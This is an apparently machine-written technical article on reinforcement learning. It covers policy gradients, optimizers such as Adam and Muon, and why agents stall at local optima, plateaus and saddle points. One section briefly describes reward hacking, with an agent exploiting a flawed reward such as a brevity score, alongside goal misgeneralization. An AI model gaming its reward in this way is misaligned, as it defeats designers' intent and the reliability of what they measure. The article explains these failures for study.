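# Local optima in reinforcement learning and the optimizer's influence on what an agent learns

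## How an agent is trained by gradients, and the ways it can end up with the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. OpenAI used this method to train an agent to play the video game Dota 2, and developers of language models now use it to make chatbots more helpful and better at mathematics and programming.

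Designers write the reward, but training sometimes produces behaviour they did not intend. Training can stall at a local optimum, a mediocre solution that no small adjustment improves. It can also settle on the wrong behaviour when several score equally well. Researchers disagree about how much these outcomes depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch of experience into a change in the agent's parameters.

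### Policy, return and the policy gradient

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward from a given moment onward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

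$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and there is usually no discounting. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of, for example, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

Training seeks parameters with a high expected return, $J(\theta)$. The natural plan is to find the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest and take a small step that way. The obstacle is that return also depends on how the environment responds, and the agent usually has no formula for that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, sets out the standard way round it. Write $J$ as a sum over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability.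 The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, and the log-probability of an episode splits into three kinds of term: one for the starting state, one for each response of the environment, and one for each action the policy took. Only the action terms contain $\theta$, so the others drop out when one takes the gradient. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

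The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage, which is the return that followed minus a baseline $b$, such as the average return. Actions that did better than the baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

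REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest way to use the formula. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, averages the bracketed expression over them, takes one gradient step, then discards the batch and repeats the process with the updated policy.

As a toy example, suppose there are two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and a single parameter $\theta$ that sets the probability of A to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected return is then $p$, and its gradient is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the gradient is 0.25. At $p = 0.001$ it is only about 0.001, even though the agent is getting almost none of the available reward. Estimating the gradient from samples makes learning there even harder, because in about nine out of ten batches of 100 episodes the agent never tries A, and the estimate is then exactly zero.

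Later algorithms keep the core of the formula. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several steps on each batch. It corrects for the policy's drift by weighting each action with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it cuts the gradient to zero once that ratio has moved further than a set margin in the direction the advantage favours. PPO also trains a second network to predict returns, which serves as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in RLVR, dispenses with that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

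$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When only one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward gradient.

Value-based methods such as deep Q-networks instead learn to estimate the return that will follow each action. They derive the policy from these estimates, typically by taking the action with the highest one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes value-based methods as looking for a fixed point of the Bellman operator, meaning a set of estimates that agree with each other from one step to the next, whereas policy-based methods adjust the policy to increase the expected return directly.

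### The agent's own behaviour generates its data

In supervised learning, the dataset is fixed before training starts. A policy gradient is an average over episodes produced by the current policy, so each update changes the data for the next one. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid a room stops collecting evidence about what is in it. Reusing old episodes is not a simple fix, because trajectories from a past policy give a biased estimate of the gradient unless the algorithm corrects for the difference between the two policies (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

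Some papers describe this as a moving landscape. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and the effective landscape as things that "co-evolve with the policy". Strictly, $J$ stays fixed if the environment and the reward do, because each setting of the parameters has one expected return, whatever happened earlier in training. Only the sampled view of $J$ changes.

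The effect may be large. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient of a language model with the running average of its earlier ones, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RLVR. They take this as a sign of the shifting landscape, but sampling noise would also push the similarity towards zero, and the measurement doesn't separate the two causes.

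### Local optima, saddle points and plateaus

Optimization software usually minimises a loss, so programmers define the loss as the negative of the return. A minimum of the loss is therefore a maximum of return, and a "bad minimum" is a local maximum of return with a higher maximum elsewhere.

A local optimum is a policy that no small parameter change improves. It is a poor optimum if its return is well below the best achievable. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but some small parameter changes raise the return and others lower it. A plateau is a region where the gradient is nearly zero although better policies exist; the two-action agent at $p = 0.001$ is on one. All three can appear on a training curve as a line that has stopped rising.

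*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a small example of a poor local optimum. There are two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right is free, and moving either way costs 2. The policy has one parameter, the probability $\theta$ of choosing "right", which must be the same in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start on the left, always choosing left costs 10 in total and always choosing right costs 2. Intermediate values of $\theta$ make the agent move back and forth, and the total cost peaks at about 13.3 when $\theta \approx 0.35$. If $\theta$ starts below that value, following the gradient takes it to 0, where it stays, even if the gradient is known exactly. The poor optimum disappears if the policy can use a different probability in each state and some episodes begin in each, a result Bhandari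 and Russo prove for finite problems.

### Four failures that share a name

People often say "bad minimum" for any training run that ends in the wrong behaviour. At least four different things can have happened.

The return may be stuck below the best achievable, as in the two-state example. Of the four cases, only this one can literally be a local optimum, and even here the cause may instead be a plateau or a lack of useful experience.

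An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour while earning a high return, because the reward itself is flawed. This is called reward hacking, and it happens when the agent exploits a gap between what the designers measured and what they wanted. For example, if a reward measures only brevity, a one-word reply that answers nothing scores well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tendency of this kind as inherent to reinforcement learning, and developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The optimizer is working correctly in these cases, and a stronger one could make the problem worse by finding the flaw sooner.

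In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct on every training episode and the agent earns it by doing what the designers wanted. For example, a delivery robot might be trained only in buildings where the mailroom is next to a red door. "Go to the mailroom" and "go to the red door" earn the same return in all of these buildings, so training, which compares behaviours by expected return, does not favour either goal. The difference appears only in a building where the red door is somewhere else, and there a robot that learned the second goal will walk competently to the red door instead of the mailroom.

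Finally, training can collapse when a step is too large. Return rises for a while and then falls, sometimes to nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in mobile networks, warns that naive policy-gradient updates can change the policy by an arbitrary amount. A bad update is more harmful here than in supervised learning because the damaged policy gathers the next batch of data, which may contain no successes to learn from. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, saw something close to this on simulated household tasks. With one of their training objectives, an agent trained with AdamW learned usefully at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but lost nearly all success at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and above.

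These failures need different remedies. Better exploration may free a stuck agent, but it won't fix a flawed reward. A smaller learning rate may prevent a collapse, though it has no obvious effect on which door the robot walks to.

### What the optimizer does with a gradient

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO each estimate the gradient, and the optimizer determines how that estimate changes the policy's parameters. In the table, $g$ is the gradient of the loss (the policy gradient with its sign reversed), $\eta$ is the learning rate, and vector operations apply to each entry separately.

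| Optimizer | What it keeps track of | Change to the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (stochastic gradient descent) | nothing | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$ |
| SGD with momentum | $m \leftarrow \mu m + g$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m$ |
| RMSProp | $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2) g^2$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$ |
| Adam | $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g$, and $v$ as in RMSProp; then $\hat m = m/(1-\beta_1^t)$, $\hat v = v/(1-\beta_2^t)$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)$ |
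| AdamW | as Adam | Adam's step, plus a separate shrinking of the weights, $-\eta\lambda\theta$ |
| Natural gradient | Fisher information matrix $F$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta F^{-1} g$ |
| Muon | $B \leftarrow \mu B + g$, for each weight matrix $W$ | $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$ (approximately), where $B = U\Sigma V^\top$ |
| Evolution strategies | returns $R_n$ of $N$ randomly altered copies | $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \frac{1}{N}\sum_n R_n \varepsilon_n$ |

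Momentum averages past gradients, which smooths out noise and keeps the parameters moving in a consistent direction. RMSProp divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Adam does both. Its running averages of the gradient and squared gradient start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Kingma and Ba (2014) correct for this in *Adam* by using the rescaled averages $\hat m$ and $\hat v$. Without the correction, RMSProp's first step is about 32 times the learning rate when $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the usual value. Kingma and Ba also point out that Adam's steps don't depend on the scale of the gradient. Doubling every reward doubles the step that SGD takes after a plain REINFORCE estimate, but leaves Adam's almost unchanged.

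The natural gradient measures distance by how much the policy's action probabilities change, using the Fisher matrix $F$. In the two-action example, $F$ and the gradient both equal $p(1-p)$, so dividing the gradient by $F$ gives 1 whether the agent picks A half the time or once in a thousand. This removes the plateau, at least for an agent that knows the exact gradient. Inverting $F$ for a large network takes a great deal of computation. Kingma and Ba describe Adam as a cautious approximation to the natural gradient that uses only the diagonal of $F$ and takes its square root.

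Muon treats the update to a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. Any matrix can be split into input-to-output patterns ($U$ and $V$) and their strengths (the singular values in $\Sigma$). Muon keeps the patterns but sets all the strengths to roughly one, using a short iteration called Newton–Schulz that avoids computing the decomposition. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation limits the method to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends an optimizer such as AdamW for all other parameters.

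Evolution strategies need no gradient. At each step, they make copies of the agent, add random noise $\varepsilon_n$, scaled by a constant, to all the parameters of each copy at once, run the copies, and move the original parameters $\theta$ towards the noise that scored well. This increases the average return of policies scattered around $\theta$, and the $\theta$ with the highest average may not be the one whose own policy has the highest return. Qiu and colleagues used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 copies per step.

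### One gradient, three steps

The differences are easiest to see on a single small matrix. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is the split into two patterns. The first has strength 4 and responds to what the two inputs have in common, and the second has strength 2 and responds to their difference.

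SGD subtracts $\eta G$, so it changes both patterns in the ratio 4 to 2.

On Adam's first step the corrected averages are $\hat m = G$ and $\hat v = G^2$ entry by entry. Their quotient is each entry divided by its own absolute value, which leaves only the signs. All four entries are positive, so Adam subtracts

$$\eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, with strength 2 on the common pattern and 0 on the difference pattern, so the layer's output does not change when the inputs are $(1,-1)$. SGD would have changed that output by $2\eta$ in each coordinate.

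Muon sets both strengths to one. Because $G$ is symmetric with positive strengths, $U$ and $V$ coincide, and $UV^\top$ is the identity matrix:

$$\eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the ideal case, both patterns now change equally, but five iterations with PyTorch's default coefficients give about 0.90 on the diagonal and −0.21 off it. These values correspond to strengths of 0.69 for the common pattern and 1.11 for the difference, so the pattern that was weaker in the gradient gets the larger step.

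None of these steps is a mistake. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, show that each one is the steepest way downhill under a different measure of how big a step is. For SGD the measure is ordinary distance. For Adam without its averages it is the largest change to any single weight, and for the $UV^\top$ step it is the most that the change can amplify any input. (Their example of the last kind is Shampoo, an older optimizer that makes the same step once its accumulation is off.)

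The three steps also differ in size, usually measured as the root mean square (RMS) of the change across all entries. Here the RMS is $2.24\eta$ for SGD, $\eta$ for Adam and $0.71\eta$ for the ideal Muon step. Two optimizers with the same learning rate can therefore change the weights by quite different amounts, so a difference in their results may come from the size of the steps instead of their direction. PyTorch has a setting that rescales Muon's steps to match AdamW's typical RMS.

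### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about why agents get stuck. Some blame poor optima and plateaus in the objective, and others blame the experience that agents collect, which can stop including the actions they need in order to improve. Researchers also disagree about how much the optimizer affects what an agent learns. Some hold that when several policies earn the same return, the choice of optimizer partly determines the agent's behaviour, because SGD, Adam, Muon and evolution strategies each have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach one of those policies over the others. Others hold that the optimizer mainly affects how fast and how steadily training proceeds, and that the reward, the data and the starting network determine what the agent learns.

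## First explanation of stuck agents: the objective has bad optima and plateaus

According to the first explanation, agents get stuck because of the shape of $J$, the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters. If $J$ has low peaks, an agent that always moves uphill may stop on one. If it has long flat stretches, the agent may cross them so slowly that training ends first. We can isolate this explanation by assuming that the agent knows the exact gradient at every step, as if it could run infinitely many episodes before each update. Any remaining failure is then due to the objective.

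One difficulty with this explanation is that researchers have proved that $J$ has no bad peaks for several important kinds of problem, even though it is not convex.

### Problems without bad optima

A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero, or points out of the permitted range. Every local optimum and every saddle point is stationary. For an arbitrary smooth objective, theory guarantees only that gradient ascent approaches some stationary point. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) criticizes earlier work for often claiming convergence to locally optimal policies from any start, when the theory supported this only for runs that began near such a policy.

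Bhandari and Russo looked for conditions under which every stationary point is a global optimum. They compared $J$ with a one-step objective, which measures how the return would change if the agent chose differently just once, in the states it now visits, and then followed its current policy. Policy iteration, a classical planning method, repeatedly solves this one-step problem. At the current parameters, the gradient of the one-step objective equals the policy gradient, up to a constant factor.

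Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- $J$ has a continuous gradient.
- The policy class is closed under policy improvement. For every policy that the parameters can express, they can also express the one that makes the best one-step change in all states at once.
- The one-step objective has no bad stationary points of its own.
- Episodes sometimes start in every region of the state space that an optimal policy visits.

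The proof starts at a stationary point of $J$, where the one-step objective is also stationary. Since that objective has no bad stationary points, no policy in the class offers a better one-step change, and closure extends this to policies outside the class. A policy that no one-step change can improve satisfies Bellman's equation, so it is optimal. The varied starting states ensure that this holds in every state that matters, including those the current policy would never reach on its own.

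These assumptions hold for the earlier finite problems with separate action probabilities for each state. They also hold for linear-quadratic control (steering a linear system at a quadratic cost) with policies that are linear in the state, and for deciding when to accept an offer with one acceptance threshold per situation. The two-state example fails the closure condition because both states share a single probability. Near "always left", the best one-step change is to stay put in both states, by choosing left in the left state and right in the right state. One shared probability cannot express that. The class does contain the optimal policy, "always right", so a policy class can contain the optimum and still have a trap.

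### Gradient domination

The absence of bad stationary points does not exclude places where the gradient is tiny and the return is poor. A stronger property, gradient domination, does. In its simplest form there are positive constants $c$ and $\mu$ such that, for all parameters $\theta$,

$$J^* - J(\theta) \le \frac{c^2}{2\mu}\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return. The left side is the shortfall, meaning how much return the agent is missing. If the gradient is zero, the shortfall is zero, and if the gradient is small, so is the shortfall. A flat stretch at a low return would violate the inequality.

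Gradient domination also guarantees a rate of convergence. If the shortfall is bounded by the square of the gradient, and the gradient changes smoothly enough, each step of gradient ascent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall. A weaker version, in which the shortfall is bounded by the gradient itself, guarantees that the shortfall after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bhandari and Russo prove the weaker version for finite problems in which gradient ascent adjusts the action probabilities directly. Adding a small penalty on near-certain choices gives the stronger version.

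The constants can be poor, however. $J$ inherits gradient domination from the one-step objective, but the bound loosens by a factor of up to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\kappa$ measures how well the starting states cover the problem, and in a finite problem it is at most one divided by the smallest starting probability. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor could be as large as 100,000. This is a worst case, and real problems may behave far better, but an objective with no bad local optima can still have a very weak guarantee on convergence speed.

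### Softmax policies: guaranteed to arrive, perhaps very late

Neural networks rarely output probabilities directly. They output one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta_{s,a'}}}.$$

In the simplest case, a table stores a separate logit for each state-action pair. Bhandari and Russo warn that their theorem has no useful content here. An action gets probability 1 only when its logit is infinitely far above the others, so the optimum lies at infinity and $J$ typically has no stationary points.

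Two papers proved that gradient ascent on a softmax table converges to the best policy: *Optimality and Approximation with Policy Gradient Methods in Markov Decision Processes* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, small enough steps, and a positive chance of starting in every state. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) cites these results along with another paper by Mei and colleagues, which reports that convergence can be arbitrarily slow depending on the initialization.

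A bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, shows why. If arm $a$ pays $r_a$ on average, the gradient with respect to its logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,(r_a - J).$$

For the best arm, $r_a$ is $J^*$, so the size of the gradient is at least $\pi(a^*)\,(J^* - J)$. This is gradient domination with a factor, $\pi(a^*)$, that depends on the current policy. When the policy almost never picks the best arm, this lower bound is close to zero even if $J$ is far below $J^*$.

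In a variant of the earlier two-action example, each action has its own logit and the better action's reward is only 0.3 higher. The gradient on the better action's logit is $0.3\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing that action. This is 0.075 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0003 at $p = 0.001$. The table shows how long the agent takes to reach $p = 0.5$ from various starting probabilities. Plain gradient ascent uses a learning rate of 1, and the last column is for an optimizer that moves each logit by 0.01 per step however small the gradient is.

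| Starting $p$ | Gradient on the better arm's logit | Steps, plain gradient ascent | Steps of fixed size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | about 22 | about 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | about 180 | about 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | about 1,700 | about 350 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000003 | about 1.7 million | about 690 |

With plain gradient ascent, the time grows in proportion to $1/p$, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $p$. With fixed-size steps, the time grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. When the gradient is exact, Adam behaves roughly like the last column because it divides the gradient by its typical size. Plateaus of this kind therefore trap only some optimizers, whereas a true local optimum stops any method that only takes small uphill steps.

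With three arms, the best arm can become less likely even though it pays more than average. Suppose the arms pay 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29, so the average return is 0.64. The gradient on the best arm's logit is positive, at 0.0036, but the gradient on the second arm's logit is 0.182, about fifty times as large. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best arm's probability falls. The agent improves quickly by moving towards the arm that pays 0.9, but this lengthens the plateau it then has to cross. Mei and colleagues named their paper *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* after this effect.

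Long tasks make plateaus worse. If an episode gives a reward of 1 only after 20 correct choices in a row, and the agent makes each one with probability 0.5, the expected return is about one in a million. The exact gradient on each choice's logit is half of that. If episodes started just before the last choice, the gradient on that choice's logit would be 0.25, which is why convergence theorems require varied starting states. These are often available in a simulator, but usually not for a robot in a kitchen.

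### A trap in two steps

For a softmax table, then, the objective can slow learning but cannot stop it. An agent can get stuck permanently when its policy cannot treat different situations differently.

Suppose an agent with no memory acts twice. Each time it plays L with probability $p$ and R otherwise. Playing L twice pays 1, playing R twice pays 0.6, and a mixture pays nothing. The expected return is

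$$J(p) = p^2 + 0.6\,(1-p)^2.$$

Its slope is $3.2p - 1.2$, so the return is lowest at $p = 0.375$ and rises in both directions from there. An agent that starts at $p = 0.3$ has a return of 0.384, and following the gradient takes it to $p = 0$, where it stays with a return of 0.6. Choosing L more often in one step helps only if the agent usually chooses L in the other step too, which it almost never does near $p = 0$.

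Now let the agent observe its first action before choosing the second. It has three probabilities: $p$ of opening with L, $q$ of playing L after L, and $u$ of playing L after R. The return becomes

$$J = p\,q + 0.6\,(1-p)(1-u).$$

If all three start at 0.3, the return is the same as before. Raising $q$ always increases the return, because L after L earns a reward of 1 and R after L earns nothing. Lowering $u$ always increases it too. Raising $p$ increases it only when $q$ exceeds $0.6(1-u)$. At first $q$ is below this threshold, so the agent learns to open with L less often. With softmax logits and a learning rate of 1, $p$ drops to about 0.25 over the first 8 steps. By then $q$ has risen above 0.5 and opening with L has become the better choice, so $p$ starts rising towards 1.

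With softmax logits, $p$ cannot fall so fast that $q$ never passes 0.6, the highest return the R route can give. The gradient on the opening move's logit shrinks along with $p$, so $p$ can fall no faster than roughly $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The gradient that raises $q$ is proportional to $p$, and the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so $q$ eventually passes 0.6. This argument requires that no probability start at exactly 0 or 1, because an agent that never opens with L gets no gradient on what to do after L.

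The shape of the objective depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the agent knows which step it is on but not what it played first. It then has separate probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two steps, and $J = p_1p_2 + 0.6(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. "Always R" is still a local optimum, because changing either step alone reduces the return from 0.6 to 0. The old minimum at 0.375 becomes a saddle point, where the return rises if both probabilities move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions.

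Saddle points are a lesser problem than local optima because a small push is enough to escape them. Zhang and colleagues prove that policy gradients with occasional larger steps escape saddles with high probability and reach approximately locally optimal policies. Their proof requires all rewards to have the same sign, and on a pendulum task they reached better policies after reshaping the reward to meet this condition. If such reshaping only adds a constant to every reward, it doesn't change the shape of an infinite-horizon $J$, so any benefit must come through its effect on sampling noise. In the two-step game, an agent that escapes the saddle can still end up at "always R", because one of the two ways up leads there.

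### Why hidden information creates local optima

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) explains geometrically why it matters whether the agent sees the full state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent does not see the full state.) A policy's return is a linear function of its state-action frequencies, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. If the agent sees the full state, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. A straight line from the current policy's frequencies to those of an optimal policy therefore stays inside the polytope, and the return changes at a constant rate along it. So every policy has a continuous path to an optimal one along which the return never falls, whatever the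 rewards are.

An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to act the same way in both. This adds polynomial constraints on the frequencies, which make the achievable set curved, so a straight line between two of its points may leave it. In the two-step game, the policy halfway between "always LL" and "always RR" plays LL in half of the episodes and RR in the other half, for a return of 0.8. An agent that observes its first action can follow this policy, but a memoryless agent with $p = 0.5$ also mixes its actions within episodes and earns only 0.4.

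The paper includes a small problem in which gradient ascent gets stuck in such a trap. It has two states and two actions, where action 1 takes the agent to state 1 and action 2 takes it to state 2. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2. In state 1 it always receives the first observation, but in state 2 it receives the first or the second with equal probability. The best policy takes action 1 on the first observation and action 2 on the second, which earns a discounted average reward of 0.833 per step.

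Müller and Montúfar ran softmax policy gradient from 15 random starting policies. Five runs ended at a strict local optimum with a reward of 0.747, where the policy takes the same action whatever it observes. An agent that always takes action 2 settles in state 2 and receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it sometimes tries action 1 on the ambiguous first observation, it gives up a reward and leaves the state where its usual action is rewarded. Any naive local search would get stuck at this optimum, so the softmax is not the cause.

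A third of the runs failed, but the paper uses this toy problem to illustrate the danger, so the figure doesn't show how common such traps are. The loss was modest, about 10% of the best reward. The paper also limits the number of traps in special cases. For an agent that observes nothing and has two actions, a typical problem with $n$ states has at most $n + 2$ stationary points, counting the two extreme policies. But finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method avoids every such trap.

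Memory helps, because an agent that remembers its last few observations can tell more situations apart. A language model reads everything it has written so far, so it cannot fall into the two-step trap by forgetting its first move. Other facts remain hidden from it, such as the contents of a file it hasn't opened or what a user meant by a vague request, and a bigger network does not reveal them. This source of local optima therefore remains in large models to the extent that the task hides information.

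### Sharing parameters between actions

A trap can also appear with one state and one decision, if the actions share parameters. For example, a bandit might have three arms, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6. A single parameter $\theta$ sets their logits to $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ makes C more likely and A less likely, and B's probability always lies between theirs.

The return has its minimum at $\theta \approx 0.75$, where the agent picks A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59. The actions share the parameter $\theta$, and at this point the contributions of A and C to its gradient cancel exactly. From any higher starting $\theta$, the gradient leads to "always C" and a return of 0.6. An agent with three separate logits and the same probabilities would not get stuck. Its gradient would be +0.068 on A, +0.068 on C and −0.135 on B, so it would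 stop picking B and continue learning from there.

The order of the arms matters as well as the number of parameters. If we swap B and C, the logits become $-\theta$ for A, 0 for C and $\theta$ for B. There is still one parameter, but the return now rises steadily as $\theta$ falls, and every start leads to A. This happens because the order of the logits matches the order of the rewards, so the agent never has to shift probability to a bad arm before reaching a better one.

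Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-Step Decision Making*, studied softmax policies whose logits are linear functions of the input. According to Lazić and colleagues, the paper shows that the number of local optima can grow exponentially with both the number of actions and the number of input features. They attribute this to policies with too few parameters for the task. The result is a worst case over possible problems, so it shows that such landscapes exist, but not that a typical task has one or that most of the optima are much worse than the best.

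### Several peaks over actions

Some policies output a single action, such as a set of motor torques, instead of a probability distribution over actions. Deterministic policy gradient methods train such policies using two networks. The critic learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The actor outputs an action, and training changes its parameters to move that action in the direction that increases $Q$. TD3 is a widely used example.

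If $Q$ has several peaks over actions, the actor can climb one that isn't the highest. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, built tasks where this is likely. In simulated walking and balancing tasks, they restricted the valid actions to separate balls in the space of torques, and actions outside the balls have no effect. In another group of tasks, the agent recommends one of 10,000 items by naming a point in a space of item features, and the system picks the nearest item. Neighbouring items may have quite different values, so $Q$ is uneven.

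Their remedy, called SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. After the first actor proposes an action $a_0$, the next one climbs a modified function,

$$\Psi(s,a) = \max\{Q(s,a),\, Q(s,a_0)\},$$

in which everything worse than $a_0$ has been filled in to the same level. This removes the peaks that lie below it. Since a flat region has no gradient, a network learns a smooth approximation of $\Psi$ for the actor to climb. The agent finally takes whichever proposed action has the highest $Q$. Over seven tasks with ten random seeds each, SAVO did better overall than a single actor, an ensemble of independently trained actors, and random sampling around one actor's output.

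Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three actors until it performed well, then removed the extra actors and left the first to act alone with the same well-trained $Q$. Performance dropped sharply, so an inaccurate critic cannot be the whole explanation. Periodically resetting the actor's weights did not help. On the ordinary versions of the walking and balancing tasks, where $Q$ has a simpler shape, the standard single actor already performed well and SAVO gave no advantage. Actors do get stuck in local optima of $Q$, but this depends on the task, and the clearest cases come from tasks designed to contain such optima.

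Jain and colleagues argue that larger networks do not solve this problem. Training a network is also non-convex, but having very many parameters often provides ways around a poor optimum. The peaks over actions, however, come from the task's rewards, so an actor with more parameters still has to climb the same $Q$. The argument applies to actors that follow the slope of $Q$ from one action to the next. A language model instead gives every token its own logit, so the policy gradient can raise the probability of one token without passing through intermediate tokens.

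### Objectives too rough for a gradient

All of these examples assume that $J$ is smooth. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) describes control problems where it isn't, because the system is chaotic and a tiny change in the policy eventually leads to a very different trajectory.

A rough calculation shows when this matters. Suppose two policies differ by a small amount $\delta$, and the gap between their trajectories grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. After about $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps the trajectories have nothing in common. Discounting shrinks all later rewards, so the remaining difference in return is at most on the order of

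$$\delta^{\,\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, the difference in return shrinks at least as fast as $\delta$, as it should for a smooth function. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the ratio of that difference to $\delta$ can grow without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, and then $J$ has no slope to follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap that doubles every 10 steps, $\alpha$ is about 0.15, so making the change in the policy 1,000 times smaller might reduce the change in return by a factor of only about 2.7. If the gap doubles every 100 steps instead, $\alpha$ is about 1.45, and the change in return shrinks at least as fast as the change in the policy.

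Such roughness could plausibly be a problem for robots with deterministic policies, long horizons and repeated contact with the ground. Strictly speaking, it does not arise when a language model samples its tokens from a softmax and the reward depends only on the finished text. There are finitely many answers up to a given length, and the probability of each is a smooth function of the parameters, so the expected reward is smooth too. The expected reward can still be very steep in some places and almost flat in others.

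### From small policies to large networks

A language model cannot have one logit parameter for every state and action, because its states are all possible texts. Its parameters are shared across states, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. The convergence proofs for tabular softmax policies do not cover this case.

Bhandari and Russo partly extend the result to policy classes that are only approximately closed, meaning that the best one-step change the class can express falls short of the true best by at most $\epsilon$. If the other assumptions still hold, every stationary point is within $\kappa\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, measured as average reward per step. They expect flexible classes such as deep networks to have a small $\epsilon$. But with $\kappa = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, even an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 allows a shortfall of 1, so the bound rules nothing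 out if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also requires the one-step objective to have no bad stationary points as a function of the network's weights, which no general result guarantees for deep networks.

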